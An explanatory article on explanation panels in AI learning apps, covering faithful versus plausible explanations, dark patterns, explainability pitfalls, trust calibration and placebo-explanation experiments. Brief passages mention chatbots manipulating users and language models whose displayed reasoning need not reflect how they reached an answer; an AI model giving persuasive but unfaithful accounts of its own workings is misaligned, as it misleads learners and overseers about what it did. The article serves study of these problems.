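# AI explanation panels in learning apps: when they inform users and when they only raise trust

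## What explanation panels in learning apps show

Many learning apps use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose exercises, mark answers or converse with the learner. An explanation panel is the part of the screen that describes how the AI works or why it produced a given result. It may be one line of text under an exercise, a chart of the learner's progress, or a longer page about the company's algorithms. Learners see little else of the AI, because the calculations usually run on the company's servers. They therefore depend heavily on the panel when deciding whether to follow the app's choice of exercise or believe its correction. A poor panel can make the app more believable without leaving them better informed.

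Apps that adapt to the individual need a learner model, a stored estimate of what the user knows. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, describe how tutoring software uses one. Within a task, the software gives hints and feedback. Between tasks, it updates the learner model with the latest results and selects what comes next. Chatbot tutors instead run on large language models, which generate text in reply to whatever the learner types.

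### The main features

*How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann, 2021) draws on 222 papers and sorts approaches by the questions users might have, such as why the system did something, how it produces its outputs, and what it estimates the user knows. Those questions correspond to three features of learning apps.

**A reason for one recommendation** is presented as the explanation for why the app chose a particular exercise, but it can contain less information than its position on the screen suggests. On Wiski, a Belgian maths platform for schools, the practice page told students: "You will automatically get the two exercises that best suit your level." Ooge, Dereu and Verbert (2023) explain in *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* that the platform picked the two exercises for which it estimated the student's chance of a correct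 answer to be closest to 70%. The message gave neither the 70% target nor the student's estimated level.

**A general account of how the system works** is meant to tell learners what data the system uses and what it does with them. Duolingo's blog post *Learning how to help you learn* says that the language-learning app's Birdbrain model takes into account both how much learners know and how hard the material is, then makes "an educated guess" about whether they will get an exercise right. Because this account is the same for everyone, it cannot explain any single exercise. It can also stay true when the system changes a great deal. The blog post's description fits both versions of Birdbrain that Duolingo's engineers described in IEEE Spectrum's *How Duolingo’s AI Learns What You Need to Learn*. The first, launched in 2020, held one number for each learner's ability. The second, which took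 over fully in May 2022, is a neural network that compresses a learner's history into 40 numbers.

**A view of the learner model**, which researchers call an open learner model, is supposed to show what the app has inferred about the learner. It is usually a level, a set of mastery bars or a line chart. Learners can partly check it, because they know things about themselves that the app does not. *Cognitive Twins* (2026) points out that learners who cannot inspect the model cannot confirm or correct its assumptions. How much a view can show depends on the underlying model. A single ability rating fits on a screen, but 40 unlabelled numbers would mean nothing to a learner. In VentureBeat's *How Duolingo uses AI in every part of its app*, Duolingo's co-founder Luis von Ahn acknowledged that Birdbrain could give a learner a 93% chance of getting a sentence right but offered "no explanation about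 what you know and what you don't know". An app with a model like that would have to calculate its mastery bars separately, and those bars might play no part in choosing exercises.

**An activity message** is a text or animation, such as "analysing your answers", that indicates only that the AI is working. ChatGPT's pulsating black dot, an example in *Hear You in Silence* (2026), shows users that the program has not frozen. Some people also take a delay as a sign that the AI is deliberating. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found this interpretation in 30.7% of open-ended comments about delays, though 45% described little or no effect.

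**Displayed reasoning** is the step-by-step text that a language model shows before or beside its answer. It is presented as the model's path from question to answer, which is a bigger claim than comes with any other kind of explanation. A student can also check the mathematics in a displayed solution line by line, whether or not the model reached its answer by those steps. The display also affects how people see the model. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants commonly took a chatbot's thinking time as a sign of effort.

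### An invented vocabulary app

The following app is invented, but it uses a common method of calculation, the Elo rating system, which Arpad Elo introduced for ranking chess players. *Applications of the Elo Rating System in Adaptive Educational Systems* (Pelanek, 2016) explains how the system works in education. The software treats each answer as a match between the learner and the exercise. Both have ratings, and the learner wins by answering correctly.

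Suppose the app rates the learner at 1,200 and an exercise at 1,250. The Elo formula gives the chance of a correct answer as

1 / (1 + 10^((1250 − 1200)/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^0.125) ≈ 1 / 2.33 ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

The constants 10 and 400 are conventions from chess. After the answer, the app subtracts the 0.43 it expected from the result, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. It multiplies the difference by a fixed update step, so less expected results change the ratings more. With a step of 20, a correct answer adds 20 × (1 − 0.43), or about 11 points, which raises the learner's rating to about 1,211. The exercise's rating drops by the same amount, to about 1,239. A wrong answer would lower the learner's rating by about 9 points.

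Designers choose the size of the step. Pelanek notes that a small step makes the estimates slow to settle, while a large one gives too much weight to the last few answers. *MARS* (2026), a rating system for personalised assessment, uses steps between 12 and 45. Ooge and colleagues used a step of 160 to allow large changes. With that step, the same correct answer would have added about 91 points.

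Now imagine four different messages beside the exercise.

The first reads: "Your rating is 1,200 and this exercise's rating is 1,250. We estimate a 43% chance that you will answer correctly." A learner who already knows the word from another language can see that the estimate is too low for this exercise. One who gets it wrong can see that the app rated a mistake as more likely than not, and need not take it as a sign of falling behind. A patient learner could also check the estimates by keeping a tally. Out of 100 exercises marked 43%, they should get about 43 right, and luck alone would seldom shift the count by more than ten, so a count of 65 would mean that the app's estimates were too low.

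The tally might also expose a flaw in the formula. If the exercise offers four options, a learner can guess, and Pelanek's correction for guessing raises the estimate from 43% to about 57%. The message also gives the odds but not the reason the app chose this exercise. An app that aimed for Wiski's 70% would have picked one rated around 1,053. To explain the choice fully, the panel would have to include the selection rule, for instance that every fifth exercise is deliberately hard.

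The second message reads, "Our AI picked this for you." This would be equally true of any other exercise in the app, and it gives the learner no figure or reason to question. Researchers call this a placebo explanation because it has the form of an explanation but gives no information about how the app reached its result.

The third reads: "Our neural network analysed your learning style." This is false. The app has no neural network, and its learner model is a single rating that doesn't describe style. The message is worse than the empty one because a learner could act on it. They might blame a run of mistakes on exercises that do not match their style, or wait for the app to adapt in a way it cannot. Even Duolingo's engineers, who have a far richer model, wrote in IEEE Spectrum that they would like to adapt to the teaching approaches that work best for each learner.

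The fourth is a three-second animation over the words "Analysing your answers". The learner can't act on this message and can only wait. The words are loosely true, since the rating does come from past answers. But the calculation takes milliseconds, so the delay falsely suggests a longer examination than the app carried out.

The exercise and the odds are the same in all four cases, so any difference in how much the learner believes the app comes from the message alone.

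### Trust, reliance and faithful explanations

Researchers disagree about how to define trust in an AI system. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the most commonly accepted definition is a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals. Ooge and colleagues based their questionnaire on a more specific definition, a user's belief that the system is competent, honest and well-intentioned. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, and the answers can depend on things that have little to do with the system's accuracy. For example, some students who used Wiski said they trusted it because the website "looked professional".

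Reliance is what a user does with the system's output, such as accepting or rejecting an answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish it from trust because a user can have one without the other. For example, a pupil may distrust an app but use it because the school requires it. Heavy reliance does not prove good judgement either, since a user who accepts every answer from an app that is nearly always right will do well without assessing any of them. Raees and Papangelis therefore reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases where users can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

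Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) stress in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that higher trust is not desirable in itself. In the vocabulary app, the rating of a learner who joined this morning is little more than a starting value, while a rating after 300 answers is based on much more data. A learner with calibrated trust would give the 43% little weight on the first day and more after a month. Some doubt should remain even then, because Elo ratings fail to capture students' abilities accurately under some conditions, which *Keeping Elo alive* examines.

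A faithful explanation correctly describes how the system reached its result. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. If a developer trains a separate program to imitate explanations that people wrote, its output may be very convincing, but nothing ensures that it matches the calculation it is supposed to explain. The message about learning styles is plausible but unfaithful. The message with the ratings is faithful because it reports the calculation the app made, and it would remain faithful even if 43% were a bad estimate.

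Checking faithfulness is easy for the invented app, because anyone can calculate the 43% from the two ratings, but much harder for language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions. Fluent, persuasive text, including displayed reasoning, can still leave out the computations that produced the answer.

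### Why companies want trust and learners cannot easily check

Learning apps earn money when people adopt them, come back and subscribe. Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q4 / FY 2025* (2026) reports 52.7 million daily users and 12.2 million paying subscribers at the end of 2025, and revenue of $1,037.6 million for the year. Duolingo's engineers wrote that learners often get frustrated and quit when material is too hard, and that users leave roughly 20% of lessons unfinished. A message that persuades learners a hard exercise was meant for them could plausibly keep some of them going, even if it is false.

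Writing on AI in education often also treats trust as a goal. Maity and Deroy (2024), in *Human-Centric eXplainable AI in Education*, call trust a foundation for adopting the technology and recommend clear explanations to build it. Trust questionnaires can conflate a learner's interests with a company's. For example, Ooge and colleagues counted students' intention to return to the platform as one component of trust.

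The evidence that trust attracts users is weaker than this suggests. Pitts (2026), in *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?*, surveyed 229 students and found that perceived usefulness best predicted their intention to use chatbots for learning, followed by enjoyment. Trust had no significant direct association with intention. The survey measured intentions rather than behaviour, and trust might still affect them indirectly by making a tool seem more useful. Companies still have a motive to raise trust, but they may overestimate how much they gain from it.

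Learners use the app because they do not yet know the subject. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and made errors the researchers had planted. The 177 participants could use an online textbook and search engines, and were offered a small bonus for reporting problems. According to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), they had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who met errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% in a group that met none. Some participants saw no need to check unless an answer clashed with what they already knew, and a beginner knows too little for many answers to clash. Participants with lower trust in the chatbot reported its errors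 correctly more often, but this correlation does not establish that lowering trust would make learners more alert.

Explanations do not reliably make up for missing knowledge. In a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Younger learners have similar trouble. In *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 investigated science problems with ChatGPT. They failed to detect vague explanations and often stopped asking too soon. They used ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date, but a better model does not remove the part of the difficulty that lay in how they judged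 the answers.

All these studies concern mistakes about the subject being taught. A learner who doubts a chatbot's statistics can check a textbook. An app's statements about its own workings are harder to check because the evidence is in the company's code and records. For example, a learner can't look up whether a neural network has analysed their learning style.

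## How to tell whether a panel informs or only persuades

Learners cannot inspect an app's code, so someone else has to judge its explanation panels, such as a researcher, a teacher choosing software for a school, a regulator, or the company's own designers. They can ask what the designers wanted the panel to do or measure how it affects users. The two approaches sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same panel.

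### Dark patterns of explainability

In 2010 Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" for an interface designed to trick people into doing things. Other researchers later sorted dark patterns into five categories. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019) applied these categories to explanations in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*. They reasoned that companies may not want to reveal how their algorithms work, so a legal duty to explain could lead to explanations that serve the company and not the user. Their examples are hypothetical, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

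Obstruction makes an explanation hard to find or understand. In one mock-up, the sentence "We use a naive Bayes classifier for our recommendations" comes with pages of technical text. A company could also bury the explanation in the profile settings, or spread the details over so many links that few people reach them. A subtler method is to name only some of the reasons. The phrase "based on factors such as" does not imply a complete list, so a company can use it to leave out a sensitive factor, such as the user's relationship status.

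Sneaking uses the explanation for another purpose. A map app might justify a route by naming shops on it, which turns the explanation into an advertisement. Forced action makes users do something before they get an explanation, such as hand over personal data or place the order. Interface interference steers users away from the explanation. For example, a booking site could start a price countdown as soon as the user opens it. Nagging interrupts users or sends them somewhere they did not mean to go, as when a click on "Why was this recommended to me?" also opens the advertiser's page.

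Most of these tricks keep people away from an explanation or exploit their wish for one. A company that wants its learning app to look clever instead wants learners to read the panel and believe it. Of these tricks, the incomplete list of reasons comes closest to serving that aim. For example, an app might give easier exercises to learners who seem likely to cancel their subscriptions. A panel with the words "Chosen using factors such as your recent answers" would be true but would omit the factor learners would most want to know about.

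Chromik and colleagues admit that designers cannot avoid all of these patterns. If a system uses hundreds of variables, a full list overloads the user and a short one gives a lopsided picture. An honest designer who wants to be brief could therefore produce the same panel as one with something to hide.

### Explainability pitfalls

*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) defines an explainability pitfall as an unanticipated harmful effect of adding an explanation, when nobody meant to manipulate the user. For example, users may trust the AI when they shouldn't or overestimate what it can do.

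Their example comes from an earlier experiment. Participants imagined they were trapped space explorers and watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of rolling boulders and lava. The robots took identical actions and differed only in how they "thought out loud". One gave reasons in ordinary sentences, another announced its actions without reasons, and the third displayed only Q-values, which are numerical estimates of how useful each available action would be. Q-values do not show why one action is better than another, and the researchers did not tell participants what the numbers meant.

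People with and without a background in AI both put unwarranted faith in the numbers, but for different reasons. Those with the background associated mathematics with logical thinking, and many expected to be able to act on the numbers later even though they could not yet make sense of them. Those without it saw the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them. The researchers had included the numbers as a baseline and had not expected them to raise trust.

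The Q-values in the robot experiment were genuine, so an explanation can report part of a real calculation and still mislead. Even the most informative message in the vocabulary app can do this. A learner who understands that 1,200 against 1,250 means slightly worse than even odds can use the ratings, but another may conclude only that an app with four-digit ratings must be clever. However, the robot experiment measured impressions of videos, and participants could not control or overrule the robots.

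### Judging by intention or by effect

Suppose two companies add the same three-second animation with the words "Analysing your answers". At the first, managers know that the calculation takes milliseconds but add the delay because it sells subscriptions. At the second, a designer adds it out of worry that an instant change of screen would confuse people. Learners in both apps come away believing that the AI has studied their work closely, so the effect is the same. The animation is a dark pattern at the first company and a pitfall at the second only because the intentions differ.

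The verdicts can also differ when a bad intention has no effect. A company may try to deceive learners with an invented message about learning styles that they all ignore.

Intention is harder to define than these cases suggest. The journal version of Ehsan and Riedl's paper, *Explainability pitfalls* (2024), adds that intention can emerge from perverse incentives, such as putting growth and adoption ahead of responsible stewardship. On that reading, a company might produce a dark pattern even though no single employee meant to deceive anyone. It is also hard to call the harm unintended if the well-meaning designer's company later finds that the animation makes learners accept more wrong corrections, but keeps it because subscriptions have risen.

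Intention is also hard to observe from outside. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), some participants who encountered manipulative chatbot behaviour hesitated to object because they could not tell whether it was deliberate. One who knew little about AI took a potentially biased suggestion for "objective fact". In *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns*, Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024) count a design as harmful if it has a negative impact, whatever the designer intended, partly because intentions are subjective and hard to discern. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) also focuses less on scheming designers and more on subtle influence that has become a normal part of everyday use, and in which users may play a part themselves.

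A panel's effect matters more than its designers' intentions when deciding whether to keep it, because a panel that misleads by accident can leave a learner as badly informed as one designed to mislead. Intention still matters for deciding whom to blame. Effects differ between users, so an average can hide a group that the panel misleads. Which effect to measure depends on what the explanation is for.

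### Seven aims of explanations

Recommender systems are programs that suggest films, books or purchases, much as a learning app suggests exercises. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) lists seven aims that an explanation in these systems can have. The table gives the paper's definitions, with invented examples from a vocabulary app.

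| Aim | Definition | Example in a vocabulary app |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | "Every fifth exercise is deliberately hard." |
| Scrutability | Allow users to tell the system it is wrong | A button marked "I already know this word" |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | "Language teachers helped us build this app." |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | "Skip this unless you need medical vocabulary." |
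| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | "Learners like you love this exercise!" |
| Efficiency | Help users make decisions faster | "Five new words, three minutes" |
| Satisfaction | Increase the ease of use or enjoyment | A cartoon owl that presents the next exercise |

An explanation can achieve one aim without another. "It is a funny comedy" is effective if it helps someone choose a film, but it is not transparent if the system picked the film because people with similar tastes had liked it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that transparency can also reduce trust when an explanation reveals undesirable behaviour. If a learning app's panel showed that learners who might cancel were given easier exercises, the app would be more transparent and probably less trusted.

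Persuasiveness is the aim furthest from honesty. According to *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), researchers evaluate it by whether an explanation makes users more likely to interact with an item, regardless of whether the explanation reflects how the model works. Persuasiveness generally benefits the provider. Trust is a more ambiguous aim. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) found that some studies expected trust to follow from transparency, while others explicitly aimed to build it. If trust itself is the goal, anything that raises it counts as success. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) warns that persuasion and other forms of manipulation could matter more than truth for an AI designed to build trust.

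Whether an explanation seems to work can depend on what is measured, as an experiment with film recommendations shows. In *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2008), 46 people read a short explanation, rated from 1 to 7 how much they expected to like the film, read other people's reviews and then rated the film again. A small gap between the two ratings meant that the explanation had given them an accurate idea of the film. The average gap was 1.38 points for a generic message, 1.14 for one that described a randomly chosen feature of the film, and 1.40 for one tailored to the participant. These differences were not statistically significant, yet participants rated the tailored explanations highest, at 3.09 on average against 2.38 for the generic ones. A 2012 paper concluded from four studies with films and cameras that personalisation made explanations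 less effective, though it may improve satisfaction.

A learning company that asks whether users like its panel would choose the personalised version. If it counts how many learners start the recommended exercise, it measures persuasiveness. Tintarev and Masthoff say the same of counting accepted recommendations, but they allow that the count may reflect effectiveness if users already know the recommended items.

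### Whether persuasion is legitimate in teaching

Persuasion can benefit the person being persuaded, as in teaching. Learners cannot fully judge the value of an exercise before they have learned what it teaches. A learner who expects to fail may skip a hard exercise, while one who believes it suits them may keep trying long enough to learn from it. Human teachers say "you can do this" without calculating the odds. On this view, if the app chooses exercises well, a panel that gives learners confidence succeeds even if they understand nothing about the algorithm.

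Researchers have long counted both education and persuasion among the purposes of explanation. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) trace both to the literature on expert systems, an older type of AI that used rules taken from human specialists. In *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust*, Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022) treat persuading people to live more healthily as a proper purpose for an explanation, but think it calls for a different form than, for example, helping firefighters with high-stakes decisions.

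A beginner may also be unable to follow a full explanation in any reasonable time. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explanation as a search for common ground. The explainer knows N concepts, of which the listener shares K, and tries them one by one until a familiar one turns up that can serve as a bridge to the new idea. If every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is

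N / (K + 1).

If the listener shares 19 of 100 concepts, the search takes five attempts on average. If the listener shares only four, it takes 20. Each attempt takes time, so it can be rational to give up and rely on trust even when both sides are honest and want the explanation to succeed. A company could argue that its learners are in this position, and that a reassuring line will help them more than a description of Elo ratings they will not finish reading.

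These arguments support encouragement and simplicity, but not false statements about the system. For the exercise with a 43% chance of success, the app could say, "This one is hard. More than half of learners at your level get it wrong." If the estimate is sound, the message is true, short and likely to make a mistake less discouraging. Verhagen and colleagues' own suggestions for healthy eating include showing low confidence when the system has no good option to recommend, so an explanation can try to convince people and still be open about its limits.

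The false message about a neural network and learning styles might also keep someone going. But persistence depends on learners' confidence in themselves, and the message raises their confidence in the app. A learner who thinks the AI understands them deeply may also believe it when it marks a correct answer wrong. Truong and colleagues call trust an inferior substitute for explanation, because people who accept something without connecting it to what they know cannot apply or adapt it on their own. They also warn that people may trust language models because of explanations that are compelling but spurious.

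The false message might motivate learners more than a true one, and an experiment could test this. It would have to compare the false message with the best true encouragement, rather than with no message, and measure both how long learners persist and how often they accept the app's mistakes. A company that has not made this comparison has little excuse for using the false message, since a true one is no harder to write.

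### Four tests

Four tests show better than questionnaires about trust or satisfaction whether a panel informs users or only persuades them, and none requires knowing what the designers intended. Questionnaires cannot make this distinction, because both kinds of panel can raise the scores.

**Does the panel change when the system's reasons change?** If the vocabulary learner's rating rises from 1,200 to 1,300, the estimated chance of success on the same exercise rises from 43% to 57%, and a panel that reports this chance must change too. The message "Our AI picked this for you" would stay the same even if the company replaced the algorithm with a random draw. Conversely, if the app ignores a learner's profile picture, a new picture should not change the stated reasons.

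An auditor with access to the system can test a panel by changing one factor at a time. Outsiders can open two accounts, answer well in one and badly in the other, and compare the panels. A panel that claims to explain one particular choice but never changes is almost certainly uninformative. A panel that does change may still be false, because a company could write ten false messages about learning styles and link each to a range of ratings, so that they change at the right moments. The test also doesn't suit general accounts of how an app works, which are meant to be the same for every exercise.

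Some explanations come from a second program that produces reasons after the main system has made its choice. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* sets out critics' objections to them, including Cynthia Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore leave something out or get something wrong. But it could still be right about the factors it names, and changing those factors one by one would show how often it is.

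**Can users predict the system's next output?** People who understand how a system works should be able to predict what it will do. *Whom are you Explaining to, and Why?* (Tintarev, 2023) describes an experiment on search results about disputed topics. A model labelled each result as for, against or neutral, and participants used an explanation to guess the model's label. The labels were right and wrong equally often. This matters because participants could have guessed the labels of an always-correct model just by reading the text. Some combinations of model and explanation led to better guesses than others.

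A learning app could run a similar test. One group of learners would see the odds and the selection rule beside each exercise, and another would see only "Our AI picked this for you". After 20 exercises, both groups would predict which of two exercises the app would offer next. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time. If the first group scored 75% and the second 55%, the first group would have learned something about the system from the panel that the second had not picked up by using the app.

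Asking learners whether they understand a system is no replacement for testing whether they can predict what it will do. *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) describes a study in which 32 people read short or detailed explanations of the data behind AI systems. The detailed versions raised perceived trust and perceived understanding, and participants preferred them despite the extra mental effort. The researchers also had participants name each system's strengths and weaknesses, but considered this a limited measure of real understanding. They could not rule out that people felt better informed than they were. A prediction test reduces this problem, but someone can predict a system's mistakes perfectly and still fail to recognise them as mistakes.

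**Can users spot the system's errors?** This test is the closest to what learners need, because it shows whether they would believe a wrong correction. Researchers plant errors or have experts check the outputs, then count separately how often users accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. Explanations do not necessarily help. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of AI for clinical decisions, cites experimental evidence that explanations may even make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

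**Can users correct or contest something?** Tintarev and Masthoff call this aim scrutability. Anik and Bunt argue that explanations that inform people without enabling them to act can raise confidence but leave them with no clear next step. They propose checking whether an explanation shows at least one appropriate next step. In a vocabulary app, that could be a button marked "I already know this word" or "My answer was also correct".

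The button must also have an effect. A tester can press it and check whether the learner model changes or a person reviews the disputed answer. A button with no effect would be like a placebo explanation, because users would feel in control without having any control. The app need not accept every correction, because beginners sometimes overestimate what they know. If a learner says "I already know this word", the app could ask a harder question about it and update the rating based on the answer.

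A panel can pass some of these tests and fail others. The tests of change and correction take little effort and identify most uninformative panels without experiments on learners. But only the error test shows whether people rely on the system more wisely, and its results are easy to misread.

### Why higher acceptance can mislead

Suppose an app's AI answers learners' grammar questions, and learners accept or reject each answer. After the company adds a panel describing how the AI checked its work, the share of right answers that learners accept rises from 80% to 90%, but the share of wrong answers they accept also rises, from 40% to 60%. The panel would look like a success if the company measured only the right answers.

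Psychologists summarise such results with a measure called d' ("d-prime"), which captures discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. In the underlying model, each answer seems more or less correct to the learner, who accepts those that seem correct enough to pass a personal threshold. Right answers seem more correct on average, but some wrong answers look convincing and some right ones look odd. The difference between how correct right and wrong answers seem on average, measured in standard deviations, is d'. A value of zero means that the learner cannot tell them apart.

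The usual calculation assumes that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. It converts each acceptance rate into a position on the standard bell curve, written z, and subtracts:

d' = z(right answers accepted) − z(wrong answers accepted)

Without the panel: 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09

With the panel: 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03

If learners saw one right and one wrong answer side by side, they would pick the right one about 78% of the time without the panel and 77% with it. This difference is too small to matter. If each group had judged 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the standard error of each d' would be about 0.2, several times the drop in d'. But the threshold has moved by almost half a standard deviation, so the panel has mainly made learners more willing to accept whatever the AI says.

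Whether that helps them depends on how often the AI is right. A correct decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. If 80% of the AI's answers are right, the share of correct decisions is

without the panel: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%

with the panel: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

The same calculation for an AI that is right half the time gives the opposite result.

| | Without the panel | With the panel |
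|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 80% of the time | 76% | 80% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time | 70% | 65% |

If p is the AI's accuracy, the panel raises the share of correct decisions by 0.10 × p, because users accept more right answers, and lowers it by 0.20 × (1 − p), because they also accept more wrong ones. The panel breaks even when p is two thirds, so it increases correct decisions above that accuracy and reduces them below it. The panel can do both in one app, for instance if the AI is reliable on verb endings and poor on idioms.

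Even the gain at 80% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because learners who accepted every answer without reading it would also decide correctly 80% of the time. The calculation also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, although learning a false rule may do more harm than doubting a true one. If accepting a wrong answer is twice as harmful as rejecting a right one, the break-even accuracy rises from two thirds to 80%, and the gain disappears.

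A panel that informed learners might also raise acceptance of right answers to 90%, but cut acceptance of wrong ones from 40% to 20%. Then d' would almost double, to 2.12. Correct decisions would rise to 88% with the more accurate AI and to 85% with the less accurate one, and the panel would not do harm at any level of AI accuracy. A company that recorded only the acceptance of right answers could not distinguish this panel from the other.

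Real users can be as uncritical as those in the example. In her lecture, Tintarev illustrated "too much" trust with research on styles of explanation. People were right 94% of the time when the system was right, and wrong 75% of the time when it was wrong. If all of those responses count as agreement with the system, d' is about 0.88. The two percentages show heavy reliance, but researchers need a comparison group to tell how much of it came from the explanations.

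Chromik and colleagues recommend comparing new explanations with a placebo explanation as well as with no explanation. In the grammar app, a second group could see only the sentence "Our AI has checked this answer". If those learners also accepted 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the details in the company's panel would have made no difference to the result.

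## Experiments with empty and false explanations

AI researchers usually trace the placebo explanation to an experiment at a library photocopier in the 1970s. Its results fall well short of proving that people will accept any reason, however empty, though many later writers have cited it as proof. Experiments with AI systems since 2019 seem to contradict one another, partly because researchers have tested very different kinds of bad explanation.

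### The photocopier experiment

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested whether people respond to the form of a familiar request without attending to its content. In a university library in New York, an experimenter approached 120 adults just before they put money into the copying machine. Some heard only a request to let the experimenter go first. Others heard "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?", which adds no information, since making copies is what the machine is for. The rest heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush.

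The researchers called the empty reason "placebic" information. They expected people to follow a mental script in which they agree to a favour if given any reason, but to start thinking when the favour was more inconvenient. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
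|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 people | 94% of 16 people |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 people | 42% of 24 people |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. People who retell the experiment often mention only the result for small favours.

Even that result depends on very few people: 14 of 15 agreed when given an empty reason, and 9 of 15 agreed when given none. The researchers' significance test combined everyone who had heard a reason, real or empty, so it did not compare the empty reason alone with no reason. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) made that comparison in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*. He found a difference of 33 percentage points with a standard error, a measure of chance variation, of 14 points,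 which only just passes the usual threshold of two standard errors. With small and large favours combined, the difference drops to 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. People clearly agreed to small favours more often than to large ones, but there are too few data to establish that the empty reason works better for small favours.

Attempts to repeat the result have not settled the question. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes described further experiments at copying machines. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were paying attention to the content. Two of the experiments, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original pattern, but Folkes had changed some of the wording, so these were only partial replications. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful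 and sometimes not. Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than what most readers have taken from the original experiment.

Langer and colleagues also tested written messages by mailing a pointless five-question survey to doctors and to people picked at random from the telephone directory. Doctors returned it 55% of the time when the covering letter took a form the researchers thought typical of doctors' mail, such as a signed request, and 32% of the time otherwise. The other recipients did not show this pattern. The researchers concluded that people have different scripts depending on the messages they are used to. An empty explanation might therefore have more effect on someone who has seen hundreds of similar panels, but the evidence for this is only suggestive because each group had about 20 people.

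The photocopier experiment suggests a hypothesis worth testing in learning apps. Starting a recommended exercise is a small favour because it takes a minute or two, while giving up an answer the learner was sure of is a larger one. If the original pattern is real, a panel with an empty explanation should be more effective at getting learners to start exercises than at getting them to accept corrections they doubt.

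### Empty reasons in a nutrition app

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the same design to software. They asked 30 people with a background in information technology to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. A mock-up app recommended salad for lunch to everyone and offered two alternatives.

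Ten participants saw no explanations. Another ten saw placebo explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten read that the app used the mother's details to calculate her calorie needs and nutritional values, and saw a level of certainty for its recommendation. The researchers called these explanations real, but the mock-up calculated nothing, so the experiment compared empty explanations with detailed but unfaithful ones.

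| | No explanation | Placebo explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed that they understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The placebo explanations seem to have made people feel they understood an algorithm they had learned nothing about. The researchers ran no significance tests because the groups were so small, but a gap as wide as 2 against 9 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The similarity between the placebo and detailed groups is less certain, because a comparison with ten people per group could easily miss a moderate difference.

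The salad choices are weaker evidence. If four of the 20 people in the first two groups were always going to pick salad, random assignment would put all four in the same group about 9% of the time. The placebo text also promised users that following the recommendation would give the best result, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". All four salad-choosers in this group said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to the promise rather than to the empty reason. An experiment could separate the two by showing one group the promise without any reason.

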